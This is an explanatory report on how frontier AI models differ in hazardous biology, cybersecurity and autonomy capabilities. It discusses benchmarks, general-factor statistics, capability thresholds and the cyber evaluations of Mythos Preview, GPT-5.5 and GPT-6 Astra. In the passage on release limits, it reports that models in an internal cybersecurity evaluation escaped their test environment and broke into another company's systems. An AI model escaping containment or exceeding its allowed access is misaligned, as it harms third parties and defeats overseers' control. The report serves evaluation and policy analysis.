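# Uneven hazardous capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and autonomy across frontier AI developers

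## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest general capability of the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies and governments test the models for three abilities that could cause large-scale harm: helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems, and carrying out long tasks without supervision, including AI research. Two models with similar overall ability can still differ widely in one of these domains. How often this happens, and why, are open questions. The gaps may only reflect companies making the same general progress at different times, or they may result from differences in their training data, training goals and products.

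For example, when OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it published a comparison with two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The first row is a general index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. The other two are tests of turning known software flaws into working attacks, called exploits.

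| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 65.7 | 63.1 |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| ExploitBench | 100% | – | 70% |

Astra scores slightly below Opus 5 on the general index but almost twice as high on ExploitGym. The near-tie on the index may be misleading, because an index can hide large differences that cancel out. In the same comparison, Astra leads Opus 5 by 97.6% to 73.2% on very hard mathematics problems and trails it by 57.2% to 63.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert questions. OpenAI also chose which benchmarks to show. Still, ranking the three models by the index alone would give the wrong order for exploits.

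This matters to whoever has to decide which companies must stop training. Suppose a government orders a halt once some model can reliably build exploits, and an OpenAI model is the first to do so. If the order binds only OpenAI, Anthropic can keep training models that are about as capable overall. If it binds every company at that general level, Anthropic must also stop, even though its models are less skilled at building exploits. The choice depends largely on how long Anthropic would need to catch up, which is hard to guess. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026, it estimated that a rival would need another six to 18 months to release something similar. By early May, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already close, and ahead on some tasks.

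### What a test in each domain measures

Biology tests mostly measure knowledge and advice, and developers usually assess chemistry along with them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions on which human experts, most with doctorates, scored 38%. By 2025 the best models exceeded that baseline by up to 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI also has models write laboratory protocols, which graders mark out of ten for feasibility, and help troubleshoot failed experiments. The best models did up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting.

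An AI model that helps people plan an experiment may not help them complete it. AISI found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites alongside that result a trial in which 153 people did the physical laboratory work. Access to AI made no significant difference to how many of them completed the stages. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026, but evidence about writing protocols should still be kept separate from evidence about doing laboratory work.

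In cybersecurity, the important distinction is between finding a flaw in software and exploiting it. An attacker needs both skills. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates them because about fifteen public benchmarks mostly measure exploit-building, while no public benchmark that can still tell the best models apart measures the discovery of flaws in source code. Some tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, short exercises in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text. A cyber range is a much longer test in which the model must find and carry out a complete multi-step attack on a simulated network.

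Autonomy tests measure how long a model can keep working usefully by itself. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The models AISI tested almost never finished software tasks of an hour or more in late 2023, but by mid-2025 models finished over 40% of them. AISI also tests models on simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers.

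Cyber and autonomy tests overlap because both can require a model to work through long tasks. A model that can't stay on task for more than an hour will fail a cyber range however much it knows about hacking, and AISI also measures cyber ability by task length. Some of the agreement between cyber and autonomy scores therefore comes from how testers build the tasks. This overlap is much smaller for sets of biology questions.

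### Training, thresholds and misleading scores

A model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing and code, called its pretraining data. Developers can add to that collection or remove a subject from it. They then train the model on chosen tasks, rewarding the attempts that succeed. Coding suits this second stage because a computer can immediately check whether a program runs. Through such choices, OpenAI trained *GPT‑6 Cyber*, announced in November 2026, to find exploitable flaws and confirm that they are real.

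A capability threshold is a level of ability in one domain at which a developer or government has said that stronger measures apply. Each domain has its own thresholds. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic uses CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. It placed Opus 5 at CB-1 but below CB-2. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later pair of models, has separate assessments for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, which is narrower than autonomy as a whole. Its levels are named High and Critical. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

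Such judgements rest on many tests and considerable discretion. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for those models, agreed that the new model fell short of CB-2 but complained that nobody could tell what score would have triggered the CB-2 threshold. The commentary also disputed Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. If a halt depends on a threshold this vague, it is also unclear when the halt would apply.

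Scores can mislead in at least three ways, each of which can create a false difference between developers or hide a real one. One is saturation, when the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them. Anthropic ran into this with Mythos Preview, when no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model. A test can also saturate well below 100%. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60–70% of the benchmark's flaws permit the kind of attack it requires, so scores are closer to the highest achievable score than they look.

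Refusals can also obscure a model's capabilities, because a model that declines to answer a dangerous question may score the same as one that cannot answer it. GPT-6 Astra refuses to write exploits for ordinary users, so OpenAI switched off the production safeguards before measuring the model's capabilities. Comparisons with a rival's model are harder. OpenAI reports that Opus 5 scored 12.5% on a test of working out what a compiled program does without its source code, while Astra scored 88.0%. But SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic blocks vulnerability scanning of compiled programs in Opus 5, and such a block could explain part of the low score. One remedy is a refusal-corrected score, which counts only the questions that a model agreed to answer. It works less well if the refused questions were also the hardest.

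Elicitation means the effort, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that, on exploit tests, Opus 5 stayed close to Anthropic's stronger Mythos 5 when each had two hours but fell behind at six. The surrounding software also affects results. AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside tools raised success on a software benchmark by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal set-up. AISI acknowledges that its own results may generally underestimate what models can do.

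### Two hypotheses and a way to place cases between them

The simplest account of hazardous capabilities is that they rise together because one underlying ability drives them. On this account, a model that reasons better, remembers more and plans further ahead will be better at both virology and hacking, whether or not anyone intended it. The rival account is that each capability requires its own data and training, so a company that doesn't train for a domain will stay behind there, however good its models are elsewhere.

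Claude Opus 5 can serve as evidence for both accounts. Anthropic did not train it specifically for cyber tasks and attributed its cyber skills to general gains, which supports the first account. SecurityWeek reported that it came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was much worse at turning them into exploits, and that Anthropic presented this as the intended result of not training it on offensive tasks, which supports the second. General gains seem to have helped the model much more with finding flaws than with exploiting them.

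Statistics offer a way to express such mixtures. If scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together across models, a single number for each model can stand in for most of them. The general factor is that single dimension of shared variation. Epoch AI publishes a scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives the score to expect from a model at any value of the ECI. The domain residual is what remains:

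domain residual = actual score − score expected from general capability

In a hypothetical example, if models at a certain ECI usually score 40% on an exploit test, a model that scores 55% has a residual of plus 15 points, and one that scores 30% has a residual of minus 10. When the expected score is close to 100%, a large positive residual is impossible, so a saturated test can't distinguish specialists from other models. The general scale should also be based mainly on tests from outside the domain, because otherwise a model's skill in the domain would partly determine its expected score.

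Under the first hypothesis, residuals are small and look like noise. Under the second, they are large, persist from one of a developer's models to the next, and change when the developer changes its training. Real cases can fall anywhere in between, and biology and cybersecurity may fall in different places. A strong general factor would not show which hypothesis is right, because companies that spend heavily on every skill at once will produce models that improve at every skill at once, even if each skill requires separate investment. Cases in which a developer leaves one domain out are more informative.

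### Domains, developers and dates

Raw percentages cannot show whether a single model is better at biology than at hacking. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 60.3% on a life-science benchmark and 42.4% on ExploitGym, but one test may be harder than the other. Comparing the two domains requires a common yardstick, such as the performance of human experts or the score expected from the model's general capability.

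Which developer leads in a domain is a separate question. Answering it requires running the same test on each developer's models, with the same budget and the same treatment of refusals, and even then the answer holds only for that domain.

Differences in release date complicate both questions because the whole field is improving so quickly. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next models it reported on exceeded that trend. At that rate, a model five months older than its rival should manage tasks about half as long even if both companies train for the same things, so its weaker result would not be evidence of specialisation. Large gaps also appear between models from the same company. On AISI's hardest cyber range,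 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while its successor GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before a technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

Astra's later release may explain part of its lead over Opus 5. But GPT-5.6 Sol also beat Opus 5 on ExploitGym, by 30.3% to 22.0%, despite scoring lower on the general index (60.9 against 63.1). This makes it less likely that release date explains the whole gap.

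### A halt on training and a limit on release

A halt on training means a developer stops the computation that makes its models more capable, whether it is pretraining new models or further training existing ones. A delay or limit on release determines when people may use an existing model, who may use it, and with what safeguards. News reports easily blur this distinction.

Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to a consortium named Project Glasswing. According to CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, its members were to find and defend against unknown software flaws. This limit kept Mythos Preview from the public, but two months later Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly stronger on cyber tests.

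A release limit also does nothing about risks inside the company, which can arise without any customer having access. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS treats the episode as a case of dangerous capability and loss of control occurring together.

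Developers can fit limits on release to a particular domain, which is an advantage over a halt on training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A single-domain trigger, a rule that halts training when a model crosses the threshold in one domain, would stop progress in medicine and mathematics as well as hacking, because they all depend on the same pretraining. A regulator could instead forbid only the later training aimed at the dangerous skill. Such a ban would achieve a lot if each capability needs its own training, but very little if they all rise together.

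## How far one general factor explains benchmark scores

Researchers have scored hundreds of models on ordinary tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, but far fewer on tests of hazardous skills. It is therefore easier to check whether capabilities rise together by using the ordinary tests. Mostly they do, which is why a single index such as the ECI works. It is harder to explain why they do, and to tell whether the same holds for biology and hacking.

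### How the index works

The ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. AI models pose the same problem, because an old model and a new one have rarely taken the same tests. Models that took both old and new tests provide the link. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model gets one number, its capability C, and each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is then

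expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises around that point. Epoch AI's example uses two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles).

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
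|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the scores, without using release dates, developers or computing power. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a critique of such scales, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size. A ten-point gain may therefore represent a larger improvement in capability at one end of the scale than at the other.

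The estimates are also uncertain, which makes it harder to identify specialist models. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. By the formula above, that interval alone gives expected ARC-AGI scores from about 50% to 66%, so a score of 62% would not be evidence that OpenAI had trained o3 specially for such puzzles.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this assumption is false but test how well it works. They fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation between models.

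Their capability estimates also predicted time horizons, the usual measure of autonomy. They accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Of the hazardous domains, autonomy therefore has the best evidence of following general capability. But the sample included models released years apart, so steady progress on everything would produce some of that agreement.

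### The Claude component

The ECI assumes a single dimension, whereas principal component analysis can show how many dimensions are needed to describe the scores. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If the benchmarks measured unrelated skills, no single component would stand out.

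Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this to the data behind the ECI. It included only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and it used the best result for any model run at several reasoning settings. Many scores were missing, so Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. This may make the data look more one-dimensional than they are, because it assumes that models with similar scores on other benchmarks would also score similarly on the missing one.

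The first component captured about half of the variation. All its weights were positive, and among the twelve benchmarks that made up most of it they ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30, so it was close to a plain average of all the benchmarks. Epoch AI compared the components with those from random data of the same shape to see which were more than chance. The first was far larger than its random counterpart, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

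The second component had large positive weights on simulated office work, operating a computer and Factorio, a factory-building game. It had large negative weights on video understanding, visual physics puzzles and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The component therefore reflects a developer's pattern of strengths and weaknesses more than how good its models are overall.

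Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their residuals. On a software benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its general capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models scored below the prediction and Gemini models scored above it. Ho and colleagues called this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were optimising for different things.

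Those analyses covered models up to 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general ECI with versions of the index that use only software or only mathematics benchmarks. Claude models still did better at software than their general ECI predicted, as they had in most generations. Their shortfall in mathematics had nearly closed, with Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both within one point of their general ECI. The software gap is probably somewhat larger than measured, because the software benchmarks also count towards the general index.

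Anthropic's weakness in mathematics then became a lead. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported 88% on Tier 4 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and about 75% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026. Corrections to the test may explain part of that jump, since Epoch AI found errors in 40% of the Tier 4 problems in the first version. Still, Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 reversed the old pattern. OpenAI has since reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra, so Tier 4 no longer shows much about which company is ahead.

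Only half of the Claude component lasted into 2026. A developer's profile can hold for several generations and then change within months, which is a problem for any rule that sorts companies by what their previous models were good at.

### Agreement across subjects and across years

A simpler check is whether two benchmarks rank models in the same order. Rank correlation measures this, with 1 meaning the orders are identical and 0 meaning they are unrelated. Epoch AI calculated it for every pair among 15 benchmarks, sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Model rankings on one benchmark therefore predict rankings on a benchmark from another category almost as well as on one from the same category.

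Much of this agreement may reflect models improving over time. METR's time horizon benchmark, for example, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Any reasonable test will rank Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL, so including models this far apart raises the correlation without showing how OpenAI and Anthropic differ today. Epoch AI itself warns of this. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

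Two studies from 2026 tried to remove the effect of release date on benchmark scores. In one of them, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) took 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks and subtracted from each score the part that the model's release date predicted. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The first component still explained most of the variation, though its share fell from 90% to 77%.

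Krakauer also looked at separate periods, using four of the benchmarks. The first component's share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later group contained only four models, so the drop is very weak evidence that developers have begun to specialise.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a larger and more recent dataset, a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The main analysis covered 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, with scores on all twelve benchmarks. It used factor analysis, which is similar to principal component analysis but considers only the variation that benchmarks share. When the analysis used three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of that shared variation. Release date explained about half of the differences between models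 on this factor. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

That drop of 14.9 points is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Adjusting for release date also removes real progress, since newer models are better. This is an advantage when comparing competing developers, because regulators would be choosing among companies whose best models came out at about the same time.

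### One factor, three or eight

Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models and labelled them reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić found only one. In 2026 Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60 models. Zhu points out that the count depends on both the data and the rule for deciding which factors are large enough to keep. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Zhu's figure is similar, but the two results aren't independent because both analyses took their scores from Artificial Analysis.

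Zhu chose a rule in advance for how many factors to keep, and only one factor met it. Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, while three factors accounted for 81%. This small improvement held for both linear prediction methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees, which predicted worse overall. Benchmark scores seem to contain some structure that a single index misses, even when no extra factor is strong enough to pass the usual test.

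The dominant factor may also reflect model size rather than an ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied a leaderboard of models whose sizes were known and concluded that the factor was largely a stand-in for size. Kearns proposed a statistical model in which size influences several separate capabilities, which in turn determine the scores. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted results on new tests better than an earlier method based on scaling laws, which are formulas that normally predict performance from size. The earlier method replaces size in those formulas with principal components of benchmark scores. If size explains much of the general factor, the factor will be less useful for comparing frontier developers, who can all afford very large models.

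The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate tasks by the abilities they require, make the more basic objection that factor analysis can detect only differences between the models in the sample. If every model of a generation has a skill, or if none does, that skill explains no variation and never appears as a factor. For example, if all frontier models became equally good at advising on dangerous viruses, a factor analysis would find no virology factor, even though every developer's models would pose that danger.

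The ADeLe Team define the abilities beforehand. Their method rates each question on 18 scales, such as attention, reasoning and several kinds of knowledge, and builds a profile of each model from its results. This keeps biological knowledge from being averaged together with other abilities. They then used the profiles to predict which questions a model would answer correctly in unfamiliar tasks. For a pair of questions, one that the model answered correctly and one that it didn't, the method gave the first a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. It is unclear how well this works for the models of late 2026, because all 15 models they tested date from March 2025 or earlier.

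### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI distinguishes two hypotheses about why capabilities rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives them all. In a "contingent" world, each capability needs its own work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

AI history offers examples of both. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next piece of text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

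Benchmark scores look much the same whether a general ability improves or a developer trains for each subject separately. If a company's new model gains ten points in both coding and chemistry, better reasoning could have produced both gains, or the company could have bought new training data for each subject.

The Claude component is some evidence for the contingent world, though Epoch AI considers it weak. Anthropic concentrated on coding and long computer tasks, and for years its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If a single ability determined all benchmark scores, that gap should not have existed. The gap's rapid closing in 2026 also looks more like a change in Anthropic's priorities than a by-product of general progress, which would have raised all scores together. But Anthropic keeps most of its training choices secret, so this is a guess.

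Developers pay heavily for specialised data and for practice environments built around particular industries. This spending would be wasteful if general training were enough, so it also suggests that skills are separate. But it isn't proof, since practice in one industry might also improve a model's performance elsewhere.

There is also evidence for the deep world. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes puzzles from an undisclosed game that models have improved at, even though developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. Models also do nearly as well on a large programming test in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results show that skills can spread beyond the tasks used in training, although puzzles and programming are close to what developers do train for. As of August 2026, Epoch AI still listed the cause of the correlations as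 an open question.

A cleaner test would use a benchmark for something very unusual and check whether scores on it follow general capability. Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so it is hard for them to tell what is unusual. People also tend to focus on benchmarks where the best models do badly, which could make skills look more separate than they are.

### From ordinary benchmarks to hazardous skills

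Few of the ordinary benchmarks measure anything hazardous. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59, of which two, ExploitBench and Cybench, are well-known cybersecurity tests and none is recognisably about dangerous biology. General science exams such as GPQA Diamond cover some biology, but a model can do well on them without being able to troubleshoot a virology experiment. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* states that the general pool has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build the Cyber-ECI. Autonomy is better covered, because the pool includes time horizons and several tests of long computer tasks.

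Developers also have stronger incentives to improve some capabilities than others. Companies advertise their coding and mathematics scores, and customers compare them, so every company has a reason to improve both. This alone could produce a strong general factor, even if no shared underlying ability drives the scores. No company competes on how well its model helps with biological weapons, and some deliberately hold that ability back. Cybersecurity falls in between, since companies can sell defenders a model that is good at finding flaws. The correlation between mathematics and coding may therefore be stronger than the one between mathematics and virology, unless a shared underlying ability drives all three.

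Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) despite being very capable in its own domain. A government that used the ECI to decide which companies a halt should cover could therefore overlook a company whose model was mediocre in general but excellent at hacking.

Even a fairly high correlation leaves plenty of room for differences. Suppose that scores in two domains are normally distributed, meaning that they follow a bell curve, and that they correlate at 0.68. Take a model one standard deviation above average in the first domain, which puts it ahead of about 84% of models. In the second domain, models like it will average 0.68 standard deviations above the mean, with a spread of

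√(1 − 0.68²) ≈ 0.73

A model that scores one standard deviation above the mean on one benchmark has about a 33% chance of scoring at least that high on a second, compared with 16% for a model picked at random. To do so, it must beat the average second score of models with the same first score by 0.32 standard deviations, or 0.44 times the spread around that average. The first result therefore doubles the chance of a high second score, but the model still falls short about two times out of three.

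The exact correlation makes only a modest difference. At 0.79, the median within a category, the chance is 37%. If adjusting for release date lowered the 0.68 correlation by as much as it lowered the average in Krakauer's data, the correlation would be 0.57 and the chance would be 30%. These figures are only illustrative, because the 0.68 comes from ordinary benchmarks and developers don't set capability thresholds at one standard deviation above average.

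The same model would have an 82% chance of being above average in the second domain. If hacking and biology were this closely related, a regulator who knew that a model was very good at hacking could be fairly confident that it was above average at biology, but not that it had crossed an equally high threshold there.

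## Cybersecurity: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

Several cybersecurity tests cover models from more than one developer, so they can show whether models of similar general capability differ in cybersecurity. Anthropic took the lead in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had it by September with GPT-6 Astra. Mythos Preview was also well ahead on general coding tests when it appeared. It is harder to judge how Astra compares with other models in general capability.

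### The main tests

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets when it tries to exploit a known flaw. It uses 41 flaws from V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and other browsers. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the patch that fixed it, and can earn 16 marks across five tiers. The tiers range from running the faulty code to making the target run code of the attacker's choosing. V8's normal defences stay on. Automatic checks award the marks, so a model can't score by claiming success.

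*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 898 tasks drawn from ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The model gets an input that triggers a flaw and has two hours to turn it into a working attack. It either passes or fails each task, and an AI judge checks that it used the intended flaw and not an easier one. Standard defences were off in the main results. The team includes staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though its academic members designed the benchmark.

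CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole multi-stage operation, including planning it and recovering when a step fails. Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, runs the benchmark and describes it in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The score is the share of runs the model finishes.

AISI's ranges also require models to carry out complete attacks on simulated networks. The Last Ones imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the scoring groups the steps into nine milestones, and models have a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text they read and write. Cooling Tower centres on industrial control systems.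 In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, no defenders fight back, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, took five months to build, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no weak path planted for models to find, and it follows many of the practices that experts recommend to defenders.

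### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete The Last Ones and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in that test's ordinary computer network, so the failure provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

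AISI then received a newer version and within weeks also had results for GPT-5.5. The completions below come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, except the GPT-5.5 result on Cooling Tower, which comes from Epoch AI.

| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
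| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ten attempts per model are too few for a firm comparison. If the later Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six successes to three about 37% of the time.

The exploit tests have more tasks. The next table gives the number of flaws on which each model reached a given stage, using the best of three attempts for ExploitBench.

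| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: triggered the flaw (of 41) | 37 | 27 | 23 |
| ExploitBench: gained partial control inside V8 | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| ExploitBench: ran code of its own | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ExploitGym: built a working exploit (of 898) | 157 | 120 | 12 |

Mythos Preview was moderately better than GPT-5.5 at triggering flaws and far better at running code. When Lee and Brumley let GPT-5.5 use OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, it ran code by exploiting one flaw. Mythos Preview's attempts cost an average of $204, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5, because ExploitBench limits turns and not spending. But weaker models often stalled with many turns left, so giving them more turns might not have helped.

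ExploitGym shows a much smaller gap. Mythos Preview built about 30% more exploits than GPT-5.5 overall, but GPT-5.5 led on the Linux kernel, 22 to 12. The two tests differ in whether defences are on. Defences add steps to an attack, and more steps magnify differences in skill. If an exploit takes five steps, a model that completes each step 80% of the time finishes about 33% of its exploits, while a model that completes each step 50% of the time finishes about 3%. A score of 18 to zero can therefore come from a modest difference in skill at each step.

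Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI combines results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of models since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of that line each new model was. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). At the earlier pace, the field would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026 and GPT-5.5's level in about late July. The two levels are therefore three to four months of ordinary progress apart, although the intervals overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

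### Why observers disagreed about GPT-5.5

People disagreed about whether the spring 2026 results showed that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview. Epoch AI attributes much of this disagreement to there being two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, and each completed three of ten attempts at The Last Ones. People who called the models equal often had this version in mind, and were right about it. The later version, which Anthropic gave to the members of Project Glasswing, was considerably stronger.

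Saturation also hid the difference between the models. Mythos Preview had scored 100% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and close to the maximum on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws. AISI's shorter cyber tasks had the same problem. Six of them would take a human expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 also completed the sixth every time.

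David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company already considered public cyber benchmarks useless by late 2025. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that testers have moved towards longer attacks in more realistic settings.

Observers disagree about whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a surprise. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In his testimony to the US Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), he argued that the new models continued a long trend. Researchers had forecast in 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test, would reach 87% in early 2026. The leading models at the start of the year scored about 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. AISI, by contrast, counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5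 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has observed.

Both views can be correct, because Meserole's evidence is about coding and finding flaws, while the clearest jump was in exploiting them. But a rise from 80% to 93% is larger than it sounds, since it cuts the failure rate by almost two thirds.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

It is much less certain that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. By Epoch AI's count, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations after its release rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving Glasswing members up to $100 million in free use of the model, and companies that search far more will find more flaws even with a model no better than the last one.

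Users reported mixed results. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large codebase, so AISLE's result doesn't show that small models could have replaced Mythos Preview.

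Older results also suggest gradual progress. Meserole cites Berkeley researchers who used the leading models of spring 2025 to find 15 previously unknown flaws, and Google's Big Sleep system, which found about 20 that summer.

Skill at exploits does help with discovery in one respect, since a model that can build a working attack can prove that a suspected flaw is real. The proof saves human experts from checking false alarms. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two security companies with access to Mythos Preview, also reported that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. This helped them decide which flaws to fix first.

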